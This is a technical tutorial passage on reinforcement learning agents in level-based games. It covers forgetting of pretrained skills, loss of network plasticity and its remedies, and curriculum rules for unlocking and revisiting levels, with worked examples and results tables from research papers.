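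*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) calls this the forgetting of pretrained capabilities. The paper divides a game into a close part, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and a far part, which it can reach only through the close part. The rules and rewards never change, but the agent's training data change as it gets further.

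They distinguish two cases. In a state coverage gap, the agent plays the far part well but doesn't know how to play the close part, as in the game with two new levels. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly faulty copy of a player that is good at the whole game, and its small errors add up, so it rarely gets far. For example, an expert with a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake on each move survives 200 moves about 82% of the time. A copy with a 1% risk survives only 13% of the time, so most of its new experience comes from the first level. Agents that learned from recordings of human players or bots are likely to have this problem.

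An agent that learned its levels in order can also develop a state coverage gap. If training on level 6 ruins its play on level 1, and every defeat sends it back to level 1, its skills at levels 2 to 5 can decay while it relearns that first level.

### An example with two states

The smallest example in the paper has two states, here called the hall and the vault, and one adjustable number, θ. The agent starts in the hall, where at each step it enters the vault with probability θ and otherwise stays. In the vault, it stays with probability f and otherwise returns to the hall. Because f depends on θ, learning in the hall also changes what the agent does in the vault. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the vault and for every step it spends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10.

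For the state coverage gap, staying in the hall pays 0, leaving the vault costs 1, and f = 2|θ − 0.5|.

| θ (chance of entering the vault) | f (chance of staying there) | Return from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The agent trained only in the vault, so it begins with θ = 0. At this setting it would stay in the vault forever if it were inside, but it never enters. Fine-tuning from the hall raises θ because entering the vault increases the return, but a higher θ also makes the agent more likely to leave. At θ = 0.11 the gain from entering more often balances the loss from leaving more often, and training stops with a return of 2.22. The return is far higher at θ = 1, but training can't get there because it moves in small steps that each improve the return, and the settings in between are worse.

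For the imperfect cloning gap, the reward is 0.99 for staying in the hall and 0 for leaving the vault. As θ rises from 0 to 0.975, f falls slowly from 1 to 0.95, then climbs steeply back to 1 at θ = 1. The expert has θ = 1 and a return of 10. A copy with θ = 0.95 leaves the vault about once in 20 steps, which makes entering less rewarding than waiting in the hall. Training therefore lowers θ to 0.08, where the return is 9.93. Training would have returned a copy with θ above 0.975 to θ = 1.

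In this second version the agent loses less than 1% of the return. At θ = 0.08 it would still stay in the vault 99.6% of the time once there, so it has mainly lost the tendency to go there. The example shows how a small error can grow, but the evidence that this does serious damage comes from larger games.

### NetHack: a faulty copy of a good player

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of a map. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a network that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, from 115 billion recorded transitions. The network scored 5,218 points, the best result for a neural agent at the time, but it rarely left the first dungeon level. They trained it further with a version of PPO, using increases in the game score as the reward. The character was always a human monk.

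| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the network's starting score by almost 90% and left it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Kickstarting, which penalises the agent for departing from the old policy on the screens it is currently visiting, doubled the starting score. The best agent's results still varied widely from game to game, sometimes ending at about 1,000 points and sometimes at 50,000.

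The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the retention methods, because the researchers turned off PPO's bonus for varied actions whenever they used one. They also tested later levels directly, which gives better evidence of forgetting. They saved 200 games played by AutoAscend, each at the point where it first entered level 4, and let each agent continue from these saves. Cloning and kickstarting consistently improved on plain fine-tuning at this level, while EWC helped only temporarily.

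They did the same for Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player has to push boxes onto targets. Cloning preserved this skill better than kickstarting. Solving Sokoban brings no immediate reward, so a plain agent has little incentive to keep the skill, but solving it unlocks equipment that is very useful later.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

The other two experiments involved state coverage gaps. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely receives a reward. The researchers trained an agent from Room 7 onward, then made it play from Room 1. With plain fine-tuning, the agent's success rate when placed in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate started to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent began reaching the room on its own, but never returned to the pretrained level. With cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed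 stable.

The overall scores of the plain and cloning agents diverged only after those 20 million steps, so a trainer watching only the score would have had no warning that the plain agent was losing its skill in Room 7. The cloning agent eventually scored higher. EWC learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score.

In the robot task, an arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object into place, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The agent had already learned the last two stages with SAC, reaching a 100% success rate. After fine-tuning with cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. Keeping old experience in the replay buffer was the next best method, followed by EWC. Plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch.

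After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, success on the final stage had fallen to zero, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. Each stage had its own output head, so the drop must have come from changes to the layers the stages shared. The agent later relearned the final stage, but with a different solution.

Results from changing the order of the stages strongly support this explanation. When the two known stages came first, plain fine-tuning did about as well as the retention methods, because the agent practised its old skills from the beginning. When the known stages came last, the benefit of pretraining shrank as the researchers added more new tasks before them. The table shows forward transfer on the final stage; 0 means the agent learned no faster than one trained from scratch.

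| New tasks before the known ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The figures for plain fine-tuning are imprecise (with one new task, the 90% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.43), but the gap to cloning is clear in every row. Larger networks didn't consistently reduce forgetting. Even small differences between the close and far parts can cause forgetting. When the new tasks were copies of the known ones with every observation shifted by a constant, a shift of 0.1 caused some forgetting and a shift of 1 caused total forgetting.

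### Why kickstarting works in one case and fails in the other

Cloning and kickstarting both use the policy cloning loss from the previous section, but cloning computes it on stored screens and kickstarting on screens from current play.

In the game with two new opening levels, all of the agent's early screens come from levels that the old policy never trained on, yet kickstarting pushes the agent to copy that policy. Meanwhile, the loss includes no screens from the ten old levels, so it doesn't preserve the agent's skill on them. Cloning avoids both problems because it protects the old skills and leaves the agent free to learn the new levels. Kickstarting also failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task.

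In NetHack, the old policy is a decent guide to the first level. An agent that stays close to it plays well enough to reach deeper levels, which then enter its training data too. The penalty for departing from the old policy also halved about every 35,000 updates, so the agent could gradually move beyond it. The cloning penalty did not fade, which may partly explain why cloning scored lower.

Even in this case, kickstarting is weak on Sokoban. The agent doesn't reach the puzzle early in training, so kickstarting has no Sokoban screens to use, while cloning keeps training the agent on the expert's moves. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible for any game with rarely visited side levels.

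### NetHack and related work since 2024

The score of 10,588 was a record for neural agents in 2024. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained a network for 30 billion steps to switch between gaining points and recovering health. After adding rewards generated with a language model, they reported a new best result on a NetHack score benchmark. Their main comparison did not include the agent fine-tuned from AutoAscend's games, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

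Large language models have since got much further in NetHack without any change to their weights. GPT-6 Astra won in September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns, using software it had written. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language-model agent. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the wins by bots and AI agents so far as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for a company that has its own system for beating the game, but their caution is fair. An agent with fixed weights can't forget in the way described here, but it won't necessarily improve either. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 tripled its NetHack score by saving notes and tools between games, while other models gained little or got worse.

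Another option is to store skills as code and train the model to use them. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 78 programmed skills, such as exploring and fighting. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study. Two small models trained with PPO gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth with these skills as with single keystrokes. Training can't erase a programmed skill, although it could still make the model worse at choosing when to use it. Even with the skills, GPT-5, the strongest model tested without further training, remained far from winning.

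Research on fine-tuning has found similar losses. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of large robot models, cites an earlier agent, VPT, whose training collapsed after some initial progress when its developers removed the penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) found that many methods for improving a pretrained agent through new experience either made it worse at first or learned very slowly. They propose increasing exploration only as the agent's measured performance allows.

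Pretraining can survive an early drop in performance. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) distinguishes between "unlearning", an initial drop from which the agent may recover, and "forgetting", which damages the pretrained network so badly that recovery becomes nearly impossible. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge falls somewhere between the two, since it recovered only part of its skill in Room 7.

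### Signs and remedies

The most useful test is to start episodes directly in the later levels:

1. Before fine-tuning, save the game at the start of every later level. If the agent can't get there, a human player or a bot can make the saves.
2. Test the pretrained agent from these saves to get a baseline. In the levels it plays well, record screens and its action probabilities.
3. Repeat the tests during fine-tuning, most often at the beginning, because the robot lost a whole skill within 100,000 steps.
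4. When the agent reaches a later level on its own, measure forward transfer there. If it is close to zero, the pretraining has brought no benefit.

If success in a later level falls while the agent is still stuck in an earlier one, cloning on the recorded screens is the best first remedy. It may need very little data. In the robot task, 100 stored samples were enough to keep good performance, though performance dropped more at the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, storing more samples was generally better. An agent with a replay buffer can instead reserve part of it for experience from the later levels. The robot experiments reserved 10%.

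Kickstarting is worth trying if the agent already plays the early levels reasonably well, especially if there are no old screens to store. EWC also works without old screens, but it did worse than cloning in all three main experiments. Another precaution, listed in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to let the pretrained agent collect a larger batch of new experience before the first update. This probably helps more with an imperfect cloning gap than with a state coverage gap, where the extra experience would come almost entirely from the early levels.

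If the game allows it, some training episodes can also start from the saved games in later levels. The agent would then keep practising those levels even when it has not met the promotion rule's requirements for the early ones.

Cloning and kickstarting also preserve old mistakes, so the trainer should weaken the penalty if the agent stops improving. The 2024 experiments don't establish how well retention methods work for very large models, because the NetHack network had only about 33 million weights and none of the tested models had more than a billion.

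## Keeping the network able to learn

An agent can remember nine levels perfectly and still learn the tenth more slowly than a fresh network would, a problem called loss of plasticity. Tests on old levels don't detect it, so the trainer has to measure forward transfer by comparing how fast a copy of the current agent and a fresh network with the same design and settings learn level 10. Both should start directly in level 10, since the fresh network couldn't get there on its own.

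Slower learning can come from lost plasticity, but also from the unhelpful habits mentioned earlier or from poor exploration that collects little useful data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, warn that reinforcement learning mixes the ability to learn with the ability to generate informative data. Training both networks on the same recorded play removes the difference in data. Habits are harder to rule out, but they should hurt on some levels and help on others, while lost plasticity should slow the agent on almost any new level.

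Researchers don't agree on one definition of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) found that some papers measure learning speed, some measure performance after a fixed amount of training, and some compare the network with a randomly initialised one. The paper itself measures gain, which is the share of its error that a network removes in k training steps. A network that lowers its error from 2.0 to 1.5 has a gain of 0.25, and one that has lost all plasticity has a gain of zero.

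### How a unit stops learning

Many game-playing networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the doorway agent computes its estimate by multiplying the output of one ReLU by an outgoing weight v. With incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and v = 1, the estimate for level 1 is 1, which is correct.

In level 2, where the doorway opens onto a pit, the estimate is 0.5 and the correct value is −1. One update with a step size of 0.5 lowers w1 to −0.25 and v to 0.625. The unit's total in level 2 is now −0.25, so its output is zero. Because updates to v are proportional to that output and the incoming weights change only when the unit is on, neither v nor the incoming weights can change again in level 2, however large the error.

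This does no harm in level 2, because an estimate of 0 makes the agent stand still. But if level 3 replaces the pit with water that the character can swim across, the features are still (1, 0) while the correct value is now 1. The estimate stays at 0 however long the agent trains. With its earlier weights, the same network would have moved from 0.5 to 0.84 in one update.

The unit is still on in level 1, where its total is 0.25. A single update on a stored level 1 example would raise w1 to about 0.01, just enough to switch the unit on in level 3. Replay can therefore reduce loss of plasticity as well as forgetting. Dohare and colleagues consider loss of plasticity most relevant for agents with a small replay buffer or none.

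### Proposed causes and how to measure them

**Inactive units.** *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes units like this one. To find them, the trainer divides each unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit that averages 0.04 in a layer that averages 0.5 counts as dormant, because its ratio is 0.08. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) also counts units that are on for more than 90% of inputs. These units can learn, but they act almost like a linear model.

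**Growing weights.** Weight growth is usually measured by the average absolute value of the weights. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and barely sensitive to others, so no single step size works well for all of them and learning slows down.

**Falling rank.** A layer with 256 units is of little use if they all respond in nearly the same way. To check this, the trainer feeds in a sample of screens, arranges the layer's outputs in a matrix and computes its singular values, which show how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. If p(i) is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

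effective rank = exp(−sum of p(i) × log p(i))

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because almost all the variation is in one direction.

**Churn** is the change that an update on one batch of screens causes in the agent's choices on screens outside the batch. The trainer can measure it by recording the action probabilities on a fixed set of screens, making one update on other data, and averaging the changes in those probabilities. In 2025, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues proposed reducing churn to preserve plasticity.

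**Shrinking corrections.** Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, add a cause that applies to agents with a replay buffer. As the buffer grows, new experience makes up a smaller share of it and so produces smaller corrections. They report that sampling recent experience more often improves learning on standard robot and Atari benchmarks. Sampling it too often would bring back the forgetting that replay is supposed to prevent.

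None of these measures is a reliable test of plasticity. When Dohare and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, their network lost more plasticity, although its inactive units, weight size and rank were about the same as without dropout. Wang and colleagues proved that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a new task. For 100 possible inputs, they constructed a network with an effective rank of 98 that can't improve at all on a certain new task, because the task depends on what the network's features leave out. A wide enough random network would very probably remove nearly all the error on that task in one step. The measures may help explain why an agent is learning more slowly, but comparing it with a fresh network is better evidence that it is.

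### The ant experiments of 2024

Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to run forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to adjust how it walked. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

Standard PPO did well until the first change at 2 million steps, then got worse and worse. Part of the problem was the optimizer, Adam, which scales each update using running averages of recent corrections and of their squares. With the usual settings, the second average reacts much more slowly than the first, so a sudden large correction can cause a huge change in the weights. Setting both decay rates to 0.99 helped considerably, but performance still declined after the first two changes. Adding L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, and continual backpropagation,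 which regularly replaces little-used units, largely preserved PPO's plasticity.

In a second experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting a good policy and then being unable to learn one again because of loss of plasticity. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which is too early to see the collapse.

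The L2 penalty alone reduced the damage, but it had to be so strong that the agent couldn't settle on the best behaviour. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a weaker penalty and gave better results. The combination also prevented the decline in two other simulated robots, which L2 alone did not always do.

A short game may not need any of this. In a separate test, Dohare and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 classes, adding five at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes up to 40 classes, but later fell behind, by 5% at the end. However, having few levels doesn't guarantee that a reinforcement learning agent will keep learning, since PPO collapsed on a single unchanging task.

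### Replacing units and resetting networks

Continual backpropagation adds a small procedure to ordinary training:

1. After each update, multiply every unit's usefulness score by 0.99. Then add 0.01 times the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Exempt units younger than a chosen age, which was 10,000 updates in the ant experiments, because new units need time to become useful.
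3. Multiply the number of remaining units in each layer by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running count.
4. When the count passes 1, take the unit with the lowest score, give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. Reset its score and age, and subtract 1 from the count.

At a replacement rate of 0.0001, the method replaces about one unit every 39 updates in a layer of 256 units. Each new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them.

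ReDo, introduced by Sokar and colleagues, instead checks the network at regular intervals and uses the same procedure to replace all the dormant units it finds, which may be many or none. In a preliminary comparison on the ant, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo performed much better than standard PPO but worse than PPO with an L2 penalty.

Shrink and perturb changes every weight:

new weight = (1 − s) × old weight + small random noise

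where s is a small number such as 0.001. Shrinking keeps the weights from growing, and the noise can revive inactive units. The amount of noise matters. In a test on images of digits, too little had no effect, and too much made the loss of plasticity worse.

A full reset periodically gives the entire network new random weights and keeps only the replay buffer, from which the network relearns. This removes every harmful change in the weights, whatever the cause.

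### Why a reset can erase the policy

The policy is stored in the weights, so an agent that resets all of them plays like a beginner until it has retrained. In a game with locked levels, it would fail in level 1 and collect no new data from later levels. PPO has no replay buffer to retrain from. A DQN or SAC agent does, but it can recover only the skills for which the buffer still contains experience.

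Replacing single units can cause forgetting too. In the example above, the doorway agent's only unit outputs zero throughout level 3 and looks useless there, but level 1 depends on it. Replacing it would let the agent learn level 3 but erase what remained of its skill at level 1. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that continual backpropagation doesn't tackle forgetting, because it scores units only on current data. They suggest a score that accounts for which units were useful in the past. Another way to protect such units would be to compute the score on batches that include screens from old levels.

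*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) uses two networks to avoid putting a freshly reset one in control. The active network plays while the passive one learns from the same experience and a shared replay buffer. At regular intervals, the passive network takes over and the method resets the previously active one, which then has time to learn before its next turn. With one training update per step, the networks swapped roles every 100,000 steps.

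The researchers tested this with SAC on four simulated robots for a million steps, with 10 runs each. The table gives the average return over the whole run, so it includes any drops after a reset. The ensemble method also keeps two networks, but lets a recently reset one help choose actions.

| Robot | SAC | Full resets | Ensemble with resets | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 614 | 527 | 595 | 656 |
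| Hopper | 157 | 154 | 188 | 216 |
| Quadruped | 377 | 568 | 608 | 618 |
| Walker | 568 | 615 | 457 | 646 |

With four updates per step, AltNet again had the highest average on three of the four robots. Its advantage over plain SAC is fairly convincing, but its advantage over other reset methods is less convincing. AltNet's 95% confidence interval lies above those of all three alternatives in only one of the eight comparisons. AltNet also worked with PPO, achieving nearly twice the return of plain PPO on an ant robot over 10 million steps, because the passive network could learn from the data the active one collected.

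All of these tasks stayed the same throughout training, so the results don't show how AltNet would do on a sequence of levels. One reason for caution is that SAC with AltNet did noticeably worse with a buffer of 400,000 steps than with one of 1 million. If the buffer no longer contains data from level 1, the next network to take over will never have learned that level, whereas ordinary training might have left part of the skill in the weights.

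McCutcheon and colleagues reset units only partially. Every 1,000 updates, their method moves each unit a fraction r of the way towards new random incoming weights and shrinks its outgoing weights by the same fraction:

new incoming weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × random weight

The fraction, r, depends on how strongly recent training has pushed the unit's incoming weights to change, relative to the average for its layer. In the main ant experiment, r was 1.5% for units at or below the average, about 0.5% for a unit 10% above it, and almost zero for a unit 50% above it.

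They tested the method with PPO on another version of the slippery ant, in which the friction changed every 20 million steps over a total of 400 million. The figures are averages over the middle half of 15 runs.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
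| Adam alone | 8,034 | −1,921 |

The researchers counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below its peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. No run with partial resets collapsed, even when the threshold was lowered to 4,000. At that threshold, Adam and every method that fully resets units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. Final returns for shrink and perturb varied widely, with some runs still above 7,000.

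Continual backpropagation did worse here than in the 2024 experiments, where it showed little or no loss of plasticity. These runs were much longer and used a different simulator and a policy network with only 32 units per layer instead of 256. McCutcheon and colleagues also deliberately trained on small batches of play, and found that larger ones delayed the collapse. Partial resets also ranked first on sequences of robot-arm tasks and simplified Atari games, but with only five runs each. These tests measured how well the agent adapted, but not whether it could still do the old tasks.

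A partial reset is gentler but can still slowly erase an old skill. If a unit stays idle through 100 resets, and each removes 1.5% of its remaining outgoing weight, only about 22% of the original weight is left. An agent that must return to level 1 would therefore still need replay or cloning.

### Could the same ideas cure forgetting?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the 2024 paper, is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure has two parts. First, the agent learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when it trains on something new. Second, the network keeps generating new units and testing whether they help, as continual backpropagation does.

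In the doorway game with its original linear estimate, separate step sizes wouldn't be enough on their own, because both levels depend on w1. A tiny step size would protect level 1 only by preventing the agent from learning level 2. But suppose the network also generates a unit that is on only when there is a doorway without a solid floor. If w1 is held at 0.5, the new unit's outgoing weight can fall to −1.5, which makes the estimate in level 2 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The estimate in level 1 is still 1, because the new unit is off there. The agent then has the correct estimate for both levels without storing any old data.

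The cure is therefore possible in principle, but nothing in the data from level 2 indicates that w1 should stay fixed, so the agent must already have learned which weights to protect. Javed says that existing models can't simply switch to these algorithms, because they have to learn how to learn while they train from scratch. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years. The 2024 experiments support the second part as a way to preserve plasticity, but they didn't test whether the combination cures forgetting.

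### AgarCL and Forager

In AgarCL, the agent controls a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells while it avoids larger ones. As it grows, it moves more slowly and its view zooms out, so the same action has different results later on. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) found that DQN, PPO and SAC all failed to learn an effective policy in the full game. In an easier version with more food, PPO learned a reasonable policy, but its performance began to drop before 100 million frames.

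Mohamed and colleagues then added shrink and perturb, ReDo or continual backpropagation to PPO in the easier version. Performance did not show the same decline with any of the three, and it tended to be higher on average, though it varied greatly between runs. Still, no method did well, and there was little sign of learning in a harder version. The researchers suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

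This result shows that preserving plasticity isn't enough to master a difficult game, but not that the three methods failed to preserve it. The researchers used standard settings instead of tuning the methods, and they did not investigate how much of PPO's decline came from lost plasticity. The result also doesn't refute Sutton's claim about forgetting, since the experiment didn't test old skills separately or include learned step sizes.

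In Forager, Tang and colleagues placed two kinds of mushroom in two regions. The same kind could be good in one region and poisonous in the other, and the rewards switched from time to time. Over 10 million steps, PPO got much worse, while DQN declined only slightly.

Penalising the distance between the weights and their starting values stopped PPO's decline completely, and shrink and perturb largely stopped it. For DQN, the same penalty and ReDo improved performance, but shrink and perturb did not. All these agents still performed well below a search program that had access to the entire world and the rewards.

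Memory helped PPO more. Adding a running average of recent rewards to its input improved its performance and slowed its decline. A recurrent version of PPO, which builds its own summary of past observations, showed no loss of plasticity and came close to the search program. For DQN, the reward average did about as well as ReDo. A run of bad rewards suggests that the rules have changed, so the agent can switch its behaviour without first changing its weights. The recurrent agent still got much worse in the freezing test described earlier, so it still needed to keep learning.

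Tang and colleagues didn't test continual backpropagation. The advantage of memory may also be smaller when the screen already shows everything that matters. In a harder version with four regions and an endless supply of new mushroom species, the PPO agents showed no loss of plasticity, but they didn't learn fast enough to keep up with the changes. None beat a program that searched only the visible area and knew the current rewards, and adding recurrence gave no clear advantage over the simple reward average.

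### Choosing a remedy

For a PPO agent, sensible first steps are adjusting Adam's settings and adding a mild penalty on large weights or on distance from the starting weights. Both add little computation. If the agent still learns new levels more slowly than a fresh network, partial resets or continual backpropagation are worth trying. McCutcheon and colleagues found that these increased training time by about 6% and 15%, respectively.

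A trainer can start with ReDo for a DQN agent. AltNet is an option for SAC if the buffer reliably covers every level and the trainer has the resources for a second network. Whichever method the trainer chooses, they should keep testing the agent on old levels, because it may need a unit in level 1 that looks idle in level 10.

If a fresh network learns level 10 just as slowly as the one trained on earlier levels, resetting units is unlikely to help. The agent may need better exploration, or a memory of what it has seen and which rewards followed.

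## Deciding when to unlock the next level and when to revisit old ones

Even an agent that keeps its old skills and can still learn makes little progress if it practises the wrong levels. The simplest curriculum is a promotion rule, under which the agent trains on a level until it passes a test, then moves to the next. Others send the agent back to old levels, pick levels by a score, or build new ones.

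The trainer's rule for moving the agent to the next level can differ from the game's. For example, a game may unlock level 2 after one success, but the trainer can keep restarting the agent in level 1 until it clears that level reliably.

### Fixed success thresholds

Suppose the agent moves on when it clears its level in at least 8 of 10 test attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 60% passes this test about 17% of the time. If it takes the test ten times without improving, it has an 84% chance of passing at least once. Requiring 80 of 100 attempts instead makes passing by luck very unlikely.

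The success rate an agent should reach before the next level unlocks depends on whether every defeat sends it back to level 1. If so, raising its success rate on each of the first five levels from 80% to 95% lets it reach level 6 in 77% of its attempts instead of 33%. If the game saves progress, practising until 95% may waste time, because an agent that succeeds 19 times out of 20 rarely meets anything it can't already handle.

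A curriculum that never returns to old levels also needs a higher promotion threshold than one that does, because an agent promoted too early gets no more practice on the level it left.

### Moving up, down and back to the start

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to walk over slopes, rough ground, stairs and scattered obstacles. Thousands of simulated copies practised at once. They all used the same policy, which PPO updated from their combined experience. Each copy had its own terrain type and difficulty level. On the stairs, for example, the steps grew from 5 cm to 20 cm. At the end of an episode, the curriculum worked as follows:

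1. A robot that had walked off the edge of its square of terrain moved up a level.
2. A robot that had covered less than half the distance its target speed required moved down a level.
3. Any other robot stayed where it was.
4. A robot that passed the highest level restarted at a randomly chosen one.

Rudin and colleagues added the last step to make the robots' experience more varied and to avoid catastrophic forgetting. With ten levels, a robot that always succeeds would spend only 1/55 of its episodes (less than 2%) on level 1 and 10/55 on level 10, because it passes through level 10 after every restart but visits level 1 only when it restarts there. If the policy gets worse at level 1, however, the robots that land there stay until the policy improves, so practice on that level increases automatically.

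This protection starts late, because no robot restarts at a random level until one has passed the top level. Until then, robots return to easy terrain only by failing and being moved down. In a game with 50 levels, the agent might not see level 1 for most of its training. A trainer can avoid this by regularly sending some copies of the agent back to a random level among those unlocked so far.

After 500 policy updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs but needed more training to climb them. After 1,000, they had reached the highest level on every terrain. The whole training run took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

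### Adding new levels to the old ones

A curriculum can also keep old levels in training as it adds new ones. *AdaCuRL* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that learn to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. Before training, it measures each problem's difficulty by the model's failure rate over many attempts, then sorts the problems from easy to hard and divides them into three or four equal buckets. Training starts with the easiest bucket, and each promotion adds the next one without removing any.

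A competence score, which starts at 0, determines when to add a bucket:

new score = old score + (average reward − 0.5) × max(1 − old score, 0.5)

The average reward is the share of correct answers among the latest 512 training samples from the newest bucket. With four buckets, the second opens at a score of 0.25, the third at 0.5 and the fourth at 0.75. If the model always gets 80% right, the first update raises the score to 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which opens the second bucket. The score then restarts at 0.25, rises to 0.475 and then to 0.63, and the third bucket opens. A model that gets only half the problems right never advances.

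A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 43.8% on five tests of mathematical reasoning when it kept the old problems, compared with 41.7% when it trained only on the newest bucket. A smaller text-only model also improved, from 31.1% to 32.3%. Li and colleagues found that the average reward on a problem had fallen in 1,048 of 5,528 revisits (19%) for the 3-billion-parameter model and in 790 of 5,854 (13%) for one with 7 billion. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since each average comes from a limited number of sampled answers.

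This design works less well when there are many levels. If the agent divides its practice evenly among 50 open levels, the newest gets only 2%. And because only the newest level counts towards promotion, the agent can lose an old skill and still advance.

In *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that some forgetting is unavoidable when a model is trained on easy problems before hard ones. Their proof assumes that each task has a single best setting of the weights and that these settings differ. Training on the last task moves the weights close to that task's best setting, and therefore away from the others.

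The assumption is too strict for many games. In the doorway game, for example, the weights (−1, 2) are perfect for both levels. The proof also counts any remaining error on an earlier task as forgetting, even if the model was trained on all the tasks jointly. In experiments, Yang and colleagues added an EWC penalty that weakened as the problems got harder. They report that it reduced forgetting by 162% on average. A reduction above 100% means training on the harder problems improved performance on the easier ones.

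### Prioritised level replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced PLR, a method that doesn't need a list of levels ordered by difficulty. In PLR, "replay" means playing an old level again with the current policy, rather than training on stored experience.

PLR gives each level a score, which is the average size of the critic's errors in predicting the return during the agent's last episode there. If the agent always clears a level or always fails it, the result is easy to predict and the errors are small. They tend to be largest on levels that the agent clears only some of the time. PLR ranks the levels by score and combines this ranking with staleness, the number of episodes since the agent last played a level:

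chance of choosing a level = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

A level's score share is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), so a smaller β gives more weight to the top ranks. Its staleness share is proportional to its staleness. The table shows three levels with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the settings used in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), which compares curricula for walking robots.

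| Level | Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Chance by score alone | Chance with staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 9% | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 2% | 24% |

Jiang and colleagues added staleness because the scores go out of date as the policy changes. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a guard against forgetting levels that the agent rarely plays. Both descriptions fit, because if the agent has become worse at level 1, a new visit updates the level's outdated score and gives the agent some practice.

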